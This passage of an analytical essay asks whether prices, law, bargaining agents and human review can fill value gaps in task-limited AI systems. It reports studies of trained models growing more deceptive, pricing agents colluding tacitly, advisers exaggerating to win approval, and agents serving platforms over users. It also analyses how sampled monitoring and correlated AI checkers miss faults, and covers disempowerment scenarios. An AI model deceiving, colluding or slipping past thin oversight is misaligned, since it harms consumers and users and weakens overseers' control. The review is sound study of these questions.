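Großmann points out that none of the studies of misaligned groups shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Shen and colleagues use the behaviour of a single Claude agent as the standard, but such agents also make mistakes. Misinformation made up 20% of the single news agent's recommendations, though its instructions set a limit of 5%. Single agents running on Opus 4.1 averaged 5.75 out of 7 for ethics when they accepted a consultancy task.

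Some team failures may therefore come from flaws in individual agents that single-agent tests don't reveal, such as not questioning a colleague's harmful instructions. If so, training agents to work in teams might help. The consultancy gap nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5, which is consistent with this. But the gap on the news task didn't change, so training individual agents better may not always be enough.

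Other experiments that Großmann reviews also had mixed results. In one, agents shared a goal, but talking privately could lead them to pursue conflicting goals, which reduced the group's performance. However, they didn't always collude after discussing it. In another, changing the order in which agents interacted could substantially change the group's decision, even with the same models and instructions.

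### Agents that compete

The agents in the consultancies and software teams were all supposed to work towards a common goal. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote product descriptions, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about the news. Simulated customers, voters and readers compared two messages at a time, and the researchers trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

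The table shows the results for this version. The first column of figures gives the trained model's win rate against the same model before training, in percentage points above 50%. The other two give the share of messages that misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Extra wins | False before training | False after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
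| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception usually increased, even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. In the most extreme case, Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled. But the absolute changes were often small. Among about a thousand product descriptions, Llama's training added roughly three misleading ones. Llama also became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation.

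Real people also chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. This supports the worry about easily measured goals, because the training rewarded approval and did not separately reward accuracy. But it isn't clear how much competition between companies adds, since a single company that trained its model to please customers in the same way might get the same result.

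Prices are a better example of an outcome that depends on several systems at once. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which language-model agents in competitive markets divided up the market and colluded tacitly, although nobody had told them to. Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

For example, suppose two petrol stations each use an AI system to set prices, and each earns 10 points a month if both charge a high price. A station that undercuts the other earns 14 points in the first month. The rival matches the lower price the next month, and both earn 6 points a month from then on. A system that maximizes only the next month's earnings will undercut, because 14 is more than 10. But over a year, undercutting earns 80 points, while keeping the price high earns 120. If the owners keep whichever systems earn the most over a year, they may end up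 with systems that never undercut each other. Each system has the bounded job of setting a price, and neither specification includes the other station's profits or a goal of making drivers pay more.

This is a problem for Ngo's suggestion that optimizers with simple goals will mostly cancel each other out. Drivers benefit when the stations' systems compete, but the systems earn more when they don't. It is uncertain how far this applies to a whole economy. Lee and colleagues note that simulations of agents with competing interests are generally small and constrained, while one with 10,000 agents gave them cooperative goals. Keeping prices high should be harder with many independent sellers, since any one of them can gain by undercutting the rest. In the city with five AI systems, though, the large landlords all use the same rent system, so it could raise their rents together without colluding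 with another system.

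## Can prices and laws stand in for values that no system holds?

The composition argument's fourth premise is that nothing outside the AI systems supplies the values their specifications leave out. Economies dealt with a similar problem long before AI. Bakers, hauliers and landlords each pursue narrow goals, and none of them fully knows what everyone values, yet most people can buy the bread they like. Economists attribute this largely to prices.

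*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the classic explanation as part of a case against central planning. Planning would be only a problem of calculation if the planner knew every resource and everything people wanted. No planner can know all this, because much of this knowledge consists of facts that people pick up on the spot, such as which ship is sailing half empty or which machine is idle. Knowledge of what people want is just as scattered, since they pursue "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Statistics can't convey all of this to a central office, because they lump together things that differ in location and quality.

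If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and a firm that makes cans buys less tin without needing to know which happened. Some users switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, and the makers of other goods adjust to those prices. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly, although only a handful know why. Hayek compares prices to the dials an engineer watches.

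Prices can also convey people's values to an AI system. If many tenants want quiet flats, rents for those flats rise, and a system that tracks only rental revenue and vacancies will advise landlords to install double glazing.

### What an efficient market requires

The first welfare theorem makes the claim about prices precise. As Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes it, a market under ideal conditions uses existing resources efficiently, so nobody could gain unless someone else lost. The conditions are demanding:

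- Buyers and sellers take prices as given, because none of them is large enough to change a price.
- People buy whatever they like best among the things they can afford, and always want a little more of something. Firms maximize profit.
- What one person or firm does affects others only through prices.
- Everything people care about has a market, including goods for delivery in future years and insurance against every risk.
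- Everyone knows the quality of what they buy.
- No firm can keep lowering its unit costs by growing, since it would then outgrow its rivals and set its own prices.

To prove this, suppose some other use of the same resources would leave one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains could not have afforded their new bundle of goods, or they would already have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least their income, or they could have bought something even better with the money left over. Together, the new bundles therefore cost more than everyone's combined income. But that income equals the value of everything the economy owns and produces, and firms already produce whatever is worth most at current prices, so the alternative is impossible.

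This proof doesn't require anyone to know what others value. A freight system would only have to maximize profit at the going prices. If the theorem's conditions held, prices would supply many of the values missing from the specifications, and the fourth premise would be largely false.

Prices can even reflect moral views. Korinek points out that if enough shoppers insist on eggs from humanely raised chickens, producers will supply them. But shoppers can only act on what they know, and producers can often hide how they treat their chickens. The theorem also doesn't cover which technologies firms will invent, so it gives no reason to expect them to develop the AI systems that would benefit people most.

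### A cost without a price

Night deliveries in the city violate the third condition. Suppose that, after covering running costs, the shops gain $50 from the first night lorry, $40 from the second, $30 from the third, $20 from the fourth, $10 from the fifth and nothing from a sixth. Each lorry also costs the families beside the ring road $25 in lost sleep. Competing hauliers charge the shops only what a lorry costs to run, so the shops order five. The shops gain $150 and the families lose $125, which leaves a net gain of $25. With three lorries, the net gain would be $120 minus $75, or $45. The fourth and fifth lorries do more harm than good, but no haulier has a reason to cancel them.

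Economists call a cost like this an externality. The council could correct it with a fee of $25 per lorry, because the shops would then order only the three lorries that are worth more than that. The freight system would act as if its specification included sleep, even though it still covered only time and fuel. But the result depends on the size of the fee. At $45, only one lorry would run and the net gain would fall back to $25, while a ban would reduce it to zero. The council therefore needs a fair idea of how much the families' sleep is worth, which is information the freight system lacks.

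Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) show in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* that similar problems arise in practically every economy. When a price changes slightly in an ideal market, sellers gain exactly what buyers lose, so nothing is wasted. This doesn't hold when some markets are missing or people lack information. For example, if buyers of used lorries can't tell good ones from bad ones, they pay a price that reflects the average quality. Anyone who sells a bad lorry then lowers the average a little for every buyer and doesn't pay for the harm.

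Greenwald and Stiglitz prove that some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off in such an economy. One of their examples is a tax on alcohol. Insured drivers don't bear the full cost of their accidents, so they take too little care, and a small tax helps by reducing drinking. The government should raise the tax until the loss to drinkers from a further increase equals the gain from fewer accidents. The proof does not cover whether a real government would find and adopt such improvements.

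Missing markets matter a great deal when AI replaces workers. Korinek notes that people can't fully insure themselves against losing a job, and that a job usually comes with friends, status and a sense of purpose, which nobody can buy separately. A firm that replaces a clerk with an AI system saves the clerk's wages, but no price reflects the clerk's other losses.

### Fixing one fault at a time

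Meeting the conditions for efficiency in one market can either raise or lower welfare if another market still violates them. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved this in 1956 in their theory of the second best, and Lipsey (2017) explains it in *Economic Policy with and without Maximizing Rules*.

Suppose a single firm runs all the city's night freight, so it can charge the shops more than a lorry costs to run. It earns the most, $90, by charging $30 above cost and selling three deliveries. It therefore sends three lorries, which is the best number for the city, even though the firm does not take anyone's sleep into account. The table shows what happens if the council brings in competing firms, a fee of $25 per lorry, or both.

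| Who runs night freight | Fee per lorry | Lorries | Shops' value minus lost sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | None | 3 | $45 |
| Competing firms | None | 5 | $25 |
| One firm | $25 | 2 | $40 |
| Competing firms | $25 | 3 | $45 |

Either reform would be right if the fault it corrects were the only fault in the market. In this example, each reform does harm on its own, and the two together return the city to where it started.

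*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2020) shows that the same mathematics applies outside economics, and it may well apply to AI specifications. If designers add sleep to the freight system's specification, the system might send its lorries past a school during the day instead. If no specification covers the air the children breathe, adding sleep may have made the city worse. A group of systems whose specifications include nine out of ten values is therefore not always better than a group that includes eight.

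*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article in the *Cato Journal*, treats the theory as a blackboard demonstration that can't advance the analysis of real policy questions. Lipsey also draws only a modest lesson from it. He agrees that governments should tax heavy polluters without first working out the effects on every other market, and says he would never have given policy advice if he had thought such a calculation was necessary. But a step towards the ideal may not be an improvement, so people have to evaluate each repair separately.

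### Who gets to bid

An efficient economy can be very unequal. If one landlord owned everything, the economy could be efficient, because nobody else could gain unless the landlord lost something. Prices also give more weight to the wishes of people who can pay more. If two families want the same quiet flat, and one can offer $800 a month and the other $500, the first will get it even if the second has a newborn and needs the quiet more.

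People who will be born in 2100 can't bid in today's markets. Their interests affect prices only if people alive today care about them or expect to profit from them. A forest owner may spare young trees because someone will buy the timber in thirty years, but nobody can collect payment today from future residents who would like the city to keep its parks.

The textbook remedy is to redistribute what people own and then let them trade, which can achieve any efficient outcome according to the second welfare theorem. But Stiglitz points out in *The Revolution of Information Economics* that the theorem is not generally true when information is imperfect. Governments can't observe how much each person is able to earn, so they tax what people actually earn.

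*Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) argues that AI agents could make it harder to tell how such a tax affects people. Someone who chooses her own hours works until a little more or less would make almost no difference to her. If an agent chooses for her, it may accept too many shifts because it also serves a platform's interests, or too few because it misunderstands her. A tax increase that leads agents to accept fewer shifts would help workers whose agents accept too many and hurt those whose agents already accept too few, but the government might see the same income in both cases.

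Zhang and colleagues tested five AI models in 4,500 runs in which the models chose work schedules for people. When their only objective was to serve the user, the models chose the schedule that scored highest for the user in essentially every run. When the researchers added a conflicting objective, Claude mostly kept to that schedule, while a GLM model tended to choose less work, a small GPT model tended to choose more, and a Qwen model sometimes chose less and sometimes more. The scenarios were artificial, but the results raise a difficulty for Hayek's argument. Prices reflect what people want because people decide what to buy and sell. If AI agents make those decisions, prices reflect the preferences the agents act on, which may differ from what people want.

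### Direct and social alignment

An AI system may do what its user wants and still harm other people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if it pursues the goals of its operator, the person or organization that runs it, and socially aligned if its goals take into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a system to keep people engaged on a social network, and it increases political polarization. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he left out something he cares about. If he finds out and carries on, the failure is social because the system is doing what he wants, even though the software could be identical.

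Better engineering can help the first Mark, but it does nothing for the public in the second case, because Mark doesn't bear the harm of polarization and may have no reason to measure it. Korinek and Balwit therefore argue that social alignment generally requires outside intervention. Governments could require impact assessments, as they do for new motorways, and could tax some harms, ban others and give injured people the right to sue. Customers and developers can also put pressure on companies. An operator who cared about everyone equally would not need any of this, but would in effect be a dictator if they misjudged what other people wanted.

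These rules can't include a complete ranking of what society prefers, because in general there isn't one. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every other way of combining people's rankings has similar problems unless one person decides. But people may agree that A is better than both B and C while disagreeing about which of B and C is better. Korinek and Balwit call a system socially aligned if it respects the comparisons on which people broadly agree. Rights often work this way, because they protect a few things and leave the rest open.

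This standard is lower than the composition argument's. If a city has no settled view of how much delivery time an hour's sleep is worth, a freight system can't lack that view. Korinek and Balwit still want politics to settle as many of these disagreements as possible.

Laws can also have gaps that don't matter until technology changes. There was once little need for laws against watching everyone all the time, because governments could not afford enough people to do it. AI has made such surveillance cheap, so the law now has to provide the protection that high costs once did. High costs may protect other values in the same way, and people may not notice until those costs fall. Korinek and Balwit also recommend imposing some rules directly on AI systems. This can make enforcement easier, since a regulator can check a lending program for bias more easily than the decisions of many loan officers.

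### Law in place of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson goes further and argues that good law matters more than whether AI systems have the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares living with robots to choosing a country to retire to. Most retirees would look for friends, low prices and safety from theft rather than study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Similarly, he says, if robots get what they want mainly through trade, what they want hardly matters to people. Once robots are far more capable than people, people could live on the income from their property, provided the robots respect it.

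Hanson thinks this could last a long time if robots use the same law among themselves as they use with people. Robots would then have a reason to preserve that law, since weakening property rights would endanger their own. In the later post *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson clarifies that robots' values make some difference, but recommends concentrating on shared institutions for keeping the peace and on having people and robots live among one another so that they form mixed alliances.

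Laws are also easier to check than values, as Katja Grace argues in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson. A company that customers pay only for cheap red paint may pollute a river to make it. People control such companies mainly through laws, because outsiders can find out, with some effort, whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but can hardly find out whether its decisions about those breaks were the best possible according to everyone's values. Grace thinks values would matter more if a single AI quickly became powerful enough to control everything, and rules would matter more if AI improved gradually and the rest of humanity still had a say. The composition argument is about many limited systems, so it fits the second case better. Lawyers have taken up the idea too. Boeglin (2026) advocates a "law-first approach" to alignment in *Aligning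 Artificial Intelligence to the Law*.

The retirement comparison works best for people who own something. A landlord could live on rents in Hanson's future, but a tenant whose only income was a wage would need the law to provide another income. Property law also protects the family beside the ring road from burglars, but not from noise unless someone gives them a right to quiet. Legislators can do this if they notice that lorries are keeping people awake and care enough to act. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that governments will depend less on people once AI does most of the work, legislators may have less reason to care.

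### Cheap bargaining

The families might not need a legislator if they could bargain with the freight companies. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can resolve externalities themselves when bargaining costs little. Suppose each lorry costs the families $25 in lost sleep, and the fourth and fifth lorries are worth $20 and $10 to the shops. If the freight companies have a right to drive at night, the families can pay them to cancel those two. If the families have a right to quiet, the shops can pay them to allow the first three. Three lorries run either way, but the families are much better off when they hold the right. But if the $25 is spread across 250 households that each lose ten cents' worth of sleep per lorry, organizing them costs far more than the sleep is worth.

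In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI agents could remove most of this cost. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. If a family has a child with asthma, its agent asks a high price for letting diesel lorries into the street, and each lorry's agent either pays this "clean air fee" or chooses another route. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to get to hospital, the agents drop the price at once. Ten thousand residents could form a coalition almost instantly to bargain with a factory. Obadia (2026), a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes a similar future in which AI agents act as people's "faithful representatives".

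This is a serious reply to the fourth premise, because the freight system would not need sleep in its specification if it had to pay for disturbing it. Instead, each family's agent would need detailed knowledge of what that family cares about. Together, these agents might come close to value completeness for the people they represent, though none would have it alone.

Krier accepts that bargaining has limits. Someone must first decide who holds which rights, and that decision can affect how many lorries run as well as who pays. If the hauliers have the right to drive and the families can afford only $5 per lorry, the families can't persuade them to cancel any, so all five run. If the families have the right to quiet and refuse less than $25, only three run. Krier leaves the initial rights to existing law and democratic politics, and suggests vouchers to help poorer people pay for agents.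 The state would also have to enforce contracts and forbid risks that no payment could make acceptable, such as the release of a deadly pathogen.

Bargaining can fail even when it costs nothing. Suppose a lorry delivery is worth $30 to a haulier, and a family with a right to quiet would allow it for either $10 or $24, with equal probability. The haulier doesn't know which and can make only one offer. Offering $24 always succeeds and earns the haulier $6. Offering $10 earns $20 but succeeds only half the time, so it earns $10 on average. The haulier therefore offers $10, and half the time a delivery that could have benefited both sides doesn't happen. Agents could solve this by revealing what their users would accept, but doing so would often get their users a worse price.

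Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose payments that don't require anyone to reveal private information. Each firm's payment depends on how far its actions differ from the market average and on an outcome that everyone can observe. A haulier that sends more night lorries than average might pay at a rate that depends on how badly residents sleep. This could work well for sleep if the city measures it, but would be hard to apply to a value that nobody can measure.

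Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to make search, negotiation and contracts much cheaper, but they consider the overall effect on welfare an open question. An agent can easily represent a house seller, because most sellers want a high price and a quick sale. A buyer may care about schools, light, safety, the commute and dozens of other things, and small errors in describing these can add up. Agents may therefore bargain best for values that are simple to state. An agent supplied by a platform may also steer its users towards whatever profits the platform.

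Making transactions easier can also create new externalities. Shahidi and colleagues point out that when applicants can use an agent to write a tailored job application with almost no effort, employers may receive so many that they find it harder to choose the right person. The effort of applying used to show that an applicant was interested. Platforms might have to charge for some actions to restore that signal.

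People without agents could lose from deals that agents make easier for others. The families and the freight system might agree to send the lorries past a hostel whose residents have nobody to bargain for them. As in any efficient bargain, the residents' sleep would count only if one of the parties cared about it. Vouchers could give the residents agents. But future generations can't instruct an agent, so someone alive today would have to decide what to ask for on their behalf.

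Bargaining also tends to deal with one change at a time. A resident might accept $10 for a taller building, $10 for a busier road and $10 for the loss of a small shop. After a hundred such deals, she might live in a city she would never have agreed to for $1,000. For questions about a neighbourhood's character, Krier suggests that agents give every person an equal vote regardless of wealth. The residents would still have to work out what kind of city they wanted and check that their agents had voted for it.

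## Can people who set and check the tasks fill the gaps?

Even Krier's bargaining agents would need people to tell them what to ask for and to notice when they had asked for the wrong thing. Other task-limited systems also get their jobs from people, who can judge the results. This is the most direct reply to the composition argument's fourth premise, that nothing outside the systems supplies the missing values. The composite includes people, who know that lorries wake sleepers even if no specification mentions it. People don't need a complete account of what they care about to do this. A resident who could never list everything that makes a street pleasant can still tell when it has got worse and say so before the next order goes out.

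A sovereign AI gives people fewer chances to do this because it doesn't wait for orders. People can step in at the beginning and end of a bounded job. The table shows what they could do about the freight system.

| Point in the work | What a person could do |
|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Decide that groceries can wait until morning |
| Setting limits | Forbid lorries on residential streets after 11 p.m. |
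| Answering a query | Tell the system whether a street with a hospital counts as residential |
| Accepting the result | Reject a timetable that sends forty lorries past the same houses |
| Revising after harm | Change the specification when residents complain |

People need more foresight the earlier they act. Someone who forbids lorries after 11 p.m. from the start has to anticipate that they would disturb people's sleep. To revise the specification later, someone only has to notice the harm and have the authority to change the system, but by then the damage may be irreversible.

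Drexler describes tools that would help at each of these points. Models trained on news, history, fiction, law and philosophy could predict what people approve of, and suggest limits that the designers hadn't considered. Such models should be better at predicting what will concern people than what they will decide. If a freight system predicted that people would care about night noise, but not whether they would accept it, it could ask them. One person's answer could then improve every copy of the system, so each user would have to give fewer corrections. Drexler acknowledges that a model of approval can only judge the consequences that someone has predicted. If the freight system doesn't predict that its lorries will wake people, the model can't flag the problem.

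### Curing cancer without defining welfare

Drexler tests the idea on the task of curing cancer without harming the patient, which comes from Nate Soares's paper *The Value Learning Problem*. A superintelligent system with only this goal might steal resources, build robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere or kidnap people for experiments. Avoiding all this seems to require knowing a great deal about human values.

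Drexler replies that nobody has to give the whole job to one system. Medical research consists of many tasks, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, managing projects and choosing between competing proposals, and separate AI systems could do all of them. Patients and physicians would still decide on treatment, while citizens' groups, regulators and legislatures would oversee the work. Laws and institutional rules already require people to oversee experiments on living subjects, so Drexler regards oversight as part of the task, and a system that planned a trial without the volunteers' consent would have failed at that task.

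A volunteer knows which risks she is willing to take, a regulator decides which side effects are serious enough to keep a drug off the market, and a legislature decides how much to spend. None of them has to define human welfare to do this. AI could make their oversight more effective by describing each proposal's likely effects on people and pointing out the parts people are most likely to worry about.

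The example shows that even a very broad task may not require a complete account of human values in any one place. But medicine has unusually strong oversight, which legislators and regulators built up long before AI. Haulage companies, by contrast, don't need residents' consent to send lorries past their homes. Oversight also works better against kidnapping than against a gradual shift of research towards diseases that affect wealthy patients, because such a shift might break no rule and give no single reviewer a reason to object.

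### Control without approving every decision

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the case for human control to the rest of the economy in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They recommend methods from engineering and computer security rather than having people approve every action an AI takes. In most settings, they argue, the reviewer would end up approving actions without really checking them, or a less safe system without a reviewer would win the business. Instead, auditors can test a system before its release, and monitors can step in when it behaves unexpectedly. A circuit breaker can stop it automatically at a set threshold. Designers can restrict its access to what its job requires and make its actions reversible. For example, the city could try a night route for a week and cancel it if residents objected, which would take far less work than approving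 each delivery.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying tasks and controlling AI, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to monitoring assembly lines. These people would work at the boundaries between AI systems that do different jobs, where some value gaps are easiest to see. The freight and planning systems discussed earlier caused harm only in combination, and someone who passed information from one to the other might notice that the new flats were next to the night route.

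Companies will be tempted to remove these boundaries and let AI do larger tasks from end to end. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to limit this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to help. But market forces discourage only errors that cost a company money, and harm to strangers, such as lost sleep, usually doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism also depends on their prediction that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. If AI does become more capable than that, the person at the boundary may no longer understand the work they are passing on.

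### How many reviewers?

A person who spends two minutes on each check can make 30 checks an hour, or 60,000 in a working year of 2,000 hours. A freight system that makes one decision a second makes about 31.5 million a year, so checking every decision would take 526 people.

The numbers for the whole world are harder to estimate. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate by the research group Epoch AI that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If each agent made one decision a day that deserved a two-minute check, the world would need about 12 million full-time reviewers, which would be a large but possible profession. If each made one such decision a minute, the world would need about 17.5 billion reviewers, roughly twice its population.

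A single reviewer could instead check a random sample of 60,000 of the freight system's decisions, or about one in 526. The table shows how well this would work for rarer and more common faults, assuming the reviewer recognized every fault in the sample.

| How often the fault occurs | Faulty decisions a year | Expected number in the sample | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 decisions | 31,500 | 60 | Almost 100% |
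| 1 in 100,000 | 315 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 32 | 0.06 | 6% |

Sampling therefore finds common faults but often misses rare ones, which is dangerous if a rare fault can do great damage. A value gap is often a common fault. If the freight system ignores sleep, it does so in every night delivery, and the sample will include many of them. The reviewer may still see nothing wrong, because each record shows a lorry arriving on time by a legal route. To find the gap, they would have to think of the people living along that route and realize that forty deliveries in one night can be too many, even if each is acceptable on its own.

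The system could also choose which decisions to send to a person. If it picked the right one in every 526, a single reviewer would be enough. A 2026 checklist for organizations in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* includes this kind of escalation, with predefined thresholds that alert a person or stop the system when it detects specified risks. Someone therefore has to specify the risks in advance. A freight system with a threshold only for lorry weight would not alert anyone to a noisy lorry. Drexler's models of human concern might fill some of these gaps, but they would have to cover nearly everything people worry about, even if they didn't capture how much each worry mattered.

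Escalation also produces false alarms. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is harmful, and the system flags 90% of the harmful decisions and 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 318,000 decisions a year, enough to keep five reviewers busy. Fewer than 1% of those will be harmful, so the reviewers may stop looking carefully.

A second AI system could check every decision at little cost. Suppose the freight system and the checking system each miss one harm in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one harm in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same harms, one in ten still gets past, and the second check only makes people more confident. A reviewing system can therefore find a value gap only if its own gaps are different or a person has told it what to look for.

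### Reviewers who agree with the machine

People who make the final decision can still be swayed by an AI system's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them, because people anchored on it. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. In such cases the person doesn't correct the system's values and may even adopt its errors.

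*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to a person's reasons, and its actions must be traceable to someone who understood them and could have influenced them. A reviewer who signs off 60,000 freight decisions a year may not meet the second condition for any of them.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) contrasts this with researcher Ben Green's argument that people are "unable to perform the desired oversight functions". On this view, requiring oversight can make matters worse because it lets governments keep using faulty algorithms without fixing them. Green would rely mainly on institutions instead of individual overseers. In the city, that would mean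 asking whether the council should use the freight system at all, rather than asking one official to catch its mistakes.

### When checking costs more than doing

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic theory around the shortage of human attention. It compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation keeps falling as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verification depends on human time and experience. The paper sorts all work into four zones based on these two costs.

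| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues say this is why people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, which they can check in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, more work moves into the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues call the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify the "measurability gap", and expect it to widen.

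A firm may profit from work that nobody has checked. Suppose each output of an AI system earns a firm $10, and a reliable check costs $4. Without a check, one output in a hundred does $1,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $10 per output. If the firm pays for only a fifth of the damage, it makes an average of $8 per unchecked output and $6 per checked one. It will skip the checks, although the unchecked output is worth nothing to society on average. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would make nothing on average from unchecked outputs, so it would check them.

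Catalini and colleagues expect that if many firms skip their checks, the result will be a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output is high but worth less and less to people. Agents would use real resources to produce things that score well on every measure but don't do what anyone intended. In the city, for example, the freight system could report record deliveries while fewer and fewer residents sleep through the night.

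The number of people who can check the work may also shrink. Senior staff learned to judge a contract or a set of accounts by doing routine work when they were junior. If AI takes over the routine work, fewer people will acquire that judgment. Experienced staff also have a reason to sell their knowledge as training data for the systems that will replace them.

Catalini and colleagues think the Hollow Economy can be avoided. They recommend that firms have people set the goals and verify the results while machines do the work in between. Governments could make firms liable for damage and treat the means of verification as a public good. They expect the same technology to produce an "Augmented Economy" if there is enough investment in verification.

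This is a theoretical model, and its forecast depends on verification remaining slow and expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor note that engineers already use formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification, on code written by AI. Where this works, checking work could become as cheap as doing it. But a proof that the freight software meets its specification can't show that the specification leaves out sleep. Formal verification would free people to look for value gaps like this one, but they would still have to find the gaps themselves.

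### Values that came with the work

Many of the people who now notice such gaps were hired for work other than reviewing. A night driver who knows the ring road may slow down outside the family's house or tell the dispatcher that the route is a bad idea. The firm hired the driver to drive, but it also benefits from the driver's knowledge of what people care about. If the firm replaces 200 drivers with software, it loses 200 people who might have noticed a problem, though it can hire someone specifically to look for problems.

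Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about whole institutions, which have served people partly because they needed human labour. Harmful industries have had to find people willing to work for them, but they could easily get competent AI workers. States that raise most of their revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent their citizens. Automation could also remove a limit on cruel regimes. Even the cruellest relied on people, who kept some influence over them, and these regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

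Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well on dividends or a basic income while most economic activity serves purposes that have little to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs. GDP could grow in both cases, so it would be a poor warning sign of either.

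Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. When technology threatens people's interests, they organize, protest and change the rules, which can slow or reverse its spread. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail if enough customers withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may act long before it can. Jedlička calls a sudden social change caused by the expectation of very advanced AI a "social singularity".

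Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer that pressure spreads from one institution to another. Companies that gain from replacing people can spend some of their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which leads to further gains. Much therefore depends on whether people resist while they can still strike, spend and vote effectively. Jedlička makes a smooth decline seem unlikely, but resistance won't necessarily supply the missing values. For example, if a protest stops night deliveries for a month but nobody changes the freight system's specification, the deliveries will resume.

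Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a way to tell delegation apart from permanent disempowerment. Delegation alone doesn't deprive people of control as long as they keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A council may have the legal right to switch off its freight system but no longer have any drivers to replace it. Sienicki and Sienicki represent the general problem as

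*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*),

where *C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for what AI systems can do at time *t* and *C*<sub>control</sub> for people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula can't show when control is about to fail. A widening gap may still leave a comfortable margin of safety, and a gap that stays the same may already be too large.

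### Advice that people like

People's approval supplies missing values only if it reflects what they care about. Drexler worries about advisory systems that learn to get their advice accepted. Suppose a routing plan is worth 8 points to the council if it adopts the plan. The chance of adoption is 50% if the adviser describes the plan honestly and 90% if it exaggerates. An adviser that maximizes expected points will exaggerate, because exaggerating yields 7.2 points on average and honesty yields 4. Drexler suggests scoring the adviser on how good the plan would be *if* the council adopted it. The score is then 8 points either way, so exaggerating doesn't raise it. But he expects competition for users to favour appealing advice over useful advice unless something counteracts it.

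Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for evidence of a related problem in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their values. In one of their examples, a resident who wants to save a forest from being cleared but is short of time asks an AI to write a comment for the public consultation. If the comment misstates the resident's position, the council doesn't learn what the resident values. If this happened with every resident's comment, the council could consult the whole city and still not learn what its residents value.

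The researchers could seldom see what people did after a conversation, so they mainly measured each conversation's potential to cause such harm. The most common severe type was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, which occurred at that level in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The potential for harm was higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, including when to send them, and seemed to use them word for word. Some later regretted it, including one who wrote, "it wasn't me".

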